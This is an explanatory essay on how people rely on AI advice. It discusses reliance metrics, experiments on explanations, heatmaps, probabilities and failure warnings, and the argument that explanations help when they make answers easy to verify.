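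An invented example shows why one rate is not enough. A doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice that is right 70 times.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (out of 70) | 48 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 30) | 20 | 8 |
| Advice accepted in total | 58 | 82 |
| Right decisions | 68 | 68 |

With explanations, the clinician accepts 12 more correct recommendations and 12 more wrong ones, so her accuracy stays the same. Without explanations, she is about twice as likely to accept correct advice as wrong advice (48/70 against 10/30). With them, she is only 1.2 times as likely (60/70 against 22/30), so her acceptance is a much weaker sign that the advice is right. In both conditions she would do better to accept all the advice, which would make her right 70 times.

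If the advice had been right 90% of the time, the same change in her habits would have raised her accuracy. An explanation that merely persuades people to accept advice can therefore look useful whenever the AI is more accurate than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case. It reports a benefit from explanations, but participants received only correct advice, so anyone who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score.

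Experimenters can learn more if people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use both answers:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

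Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. When a doctor and an AI system agree on the right diagnosis, her final answer doesn't show whether she can tell good advice from bad.

None of these measures uses reported trust. At the milk plant, operators' trust ratings poorly predicted how much they used the pump's automatic mode. Trust still matters, because it affects which mistakes people make. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. An explanation that raises every doctor's trust would lead them to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

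Even whether someone rejects wrong advice can be a poor standard for judging a single decision. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the lender should have accepted the advice for one application and rejected it for the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people defer to the AI when it is *expected* to do better than they would. This is fairer to the lender, but it requires an estimate of how well the lender and the AI each do on similar cases.

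### Three experiments that disagree

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles that required working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a heatmap or a written explanation, and could change their own answer each time.

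| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8 | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved clinicians' accuracy without raising their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. Measuring confidence alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the explanation helped and the answer did not.

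A second experiment used harder puzzles and divided 100 people into five groups. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. The group without AI support was right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI support were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, with no significant differences among those four. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes.

But the same team then found a large benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people.

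| Support | Correct advice accepted (%) | Wrong advice corrected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The language model's explanations improved both rates, so they did more than persuade. People who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI alone, though they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The groups are small, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, so one set is probably an error. Even so, the 24-point gap over the AI's answer alone is hard to dismiss.

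Explanations also helped in a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, each team answered, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question. However, the agents wrote their own explanations, and the researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been more convincing for other reasons.

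The tournament also showed that people can look for the wrong things in an explanation. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were signs that an agent was right, but quotations and superficial similarity to the question swayed players more. Players were especially likely to go wrong when an agent agreed with them. If one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

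Srinivasan and Thomason studied when to give explanations. Their participants each answered 30 questions and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every one. Some saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their last rating was 4 or lower. At those times, on questions where they had first disagreed with the AI, they rejected correct advice 13% to 31% less often than people who never saw explanations. Their final accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. Their combined rate of rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice also fell, so they had not simply become more credulous.

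Always showing explanations didn't have the same benefit, and it lowered doctors' accuracy on a diagnosis task. When trust was above 8, showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong helped, as did making them wait ten seconds before deciding. A hospital would find this hard to copy, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour and had to keep asking them about it. The study also had only 20 doctors in each group.

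The explanations in their main experiments could not have been faithful, because the AI had no reasons for its answers. It was a simulation that chose right or wrong answers at random with set probabilities, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations separately. If such explanations improve decisions, it must be because people learn something from them about the question, not about the system. Faithfulness may matter much less to someone deciding whether one answer is right than to an auditor who wants to know how a model works.

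### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld offer the leading account of why some explanations help and others don't. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it with her finger and see whether it crosses a wall. (The check works in one direction only, since a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.)

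The saving can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a task takes s minutes to solve and the explained answer takes c minutes to check, and the AI is right with probability p. Someone who always checks, and solves the task herself only when the check fails, spends on average

c + (1 − p) × s

minutes. This is less than s if c is less than p × s. With an AI that is right 60% of the time and a task that takes ten minutes, the check has to take less than six.

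If a person can reliably check an AI's answers, even a poor AI can make the two of them more accurate together. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person labels pictures correctly 80% of the time and the AI only 10%. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and labels the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. But checking would save her time only if it took less than a tenth as long as labelling the picture.

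The *JAMA* heatmaps fail this test, because a clinician checking whether a patient has pneumonia still has to read the X-ray, the laboratory results and the history, which is the whole task. The diagnosis can be right or wrong whether the heatmap highlights the lungs or the bones. By contrast, an agent's explanation made its mistake easy to find on one trivia question, which was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. A player who knows that boron and fluorine are elements 5 and 9 can find that mistake in seconds, because the answer must be element 7, nitrogen.

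Fok and Weld list 29 earlier comparisons of people working with and without an AI's explanations. They judge that the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion.

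The LSAT experiment is a better test of Fok and Weld's account because it came later, and the result counts partly against them. They had classified an earlier experiment on logical reasoning as one where the explanation did *not* allow verification. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment, which helped much less than the language model's. Fok and Weld could reply that the language model's explanations were easier to check, and participants did rate them as clearer. That may well be right, but if they can reclassify a task after each result, their account doesn't predict much. The visual puzzles raise the same difficulty, because if a written explanation states the rule behind a pattern, people ought to be able to check it against the panels, yet these explanations didn't help.

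A proper test would separately measure how hard it is to check an answer. One group of people would solve the tasks, and another would see answers with explanations and say which were right. Researchers would record both groups' time and accuracy, then use those figures to predict which explanations will improve decisions in a third group. Until someone does this, the account explains well why heatmaps disappoint but is less certain as a guide to which written explanations will help.

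### Telling people where the system fails

People can also use a description of an AI's past mistakes to learn when to reject its advice. The description helps them predict the AI's errors without giving the reasons for them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one group of five harder items and 20% of another. Some participants saw a warning on the harder items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

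On the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, while people with the AI alone were not. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the evidence that the warnings themselves helped is fairly weak. On the satellite image task, where people were about 90% accurate unaided, nothing made a significant difference. The warnings didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI on any task.

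The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People did worse on these with the AI's answers than with no AI, and the warnings removed that harm. The heatmaps in the *JAMA* experiment did not remove this kind of harm. The participants could tell the woodpeckers apart on their own, so they only needed to know when to ignore the AI.

Participants asked to spot fake reviews couldn't do the task themselves. Every review was either real or fake, so they could have reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, as the loan officer did with self-employed applicants. They would then have been right on 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, 3 of the first harder group and 4 of the second, or 87% overall. Accepting every answer would have made them right 73% of the time. Yet participants with warnings averaged below 73%. They did no better than those without warnings on the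 harder reviews, but were more accurate on the ordinary ones, where they relied on the AI more.

Cabrera and colleagues didn't test explanations, so their results can't show which kind of information helps more. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues come closer because they compared explanations with probabilities, which show how likely the AI is to be wrong but not why. On the visual puzzles, people with probabilities scored 60.5% and people with written explanations scored about 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, people with explanations scored 25 points higher, so neither kind of information is better for every task.

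People may also make poor use of information about failure. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards how accurate the puzzle answers would have been under a fixed rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, 9 points higher than participants achieved with the same probabilities. The trivia players did better with a simpler decision. On another type of question, they could silence an agent for the rest of the game, and they decided mainly by its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, although they usually did so too late.

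In the *JAMA* experiment, a warning that the model predicts pneumonia too often in patients over 80 would probably have helped more than a heatmap. Clinicians would have known which predictions to ignore, and they were right 73% of the time without seeing any predictions. Nobody tested such a warning, and it would work only if someone had already found the pattern, for example by comparing the model's mistakes across age groups. The hospital would also have to repeat the comparison whenever the developer updated the model.
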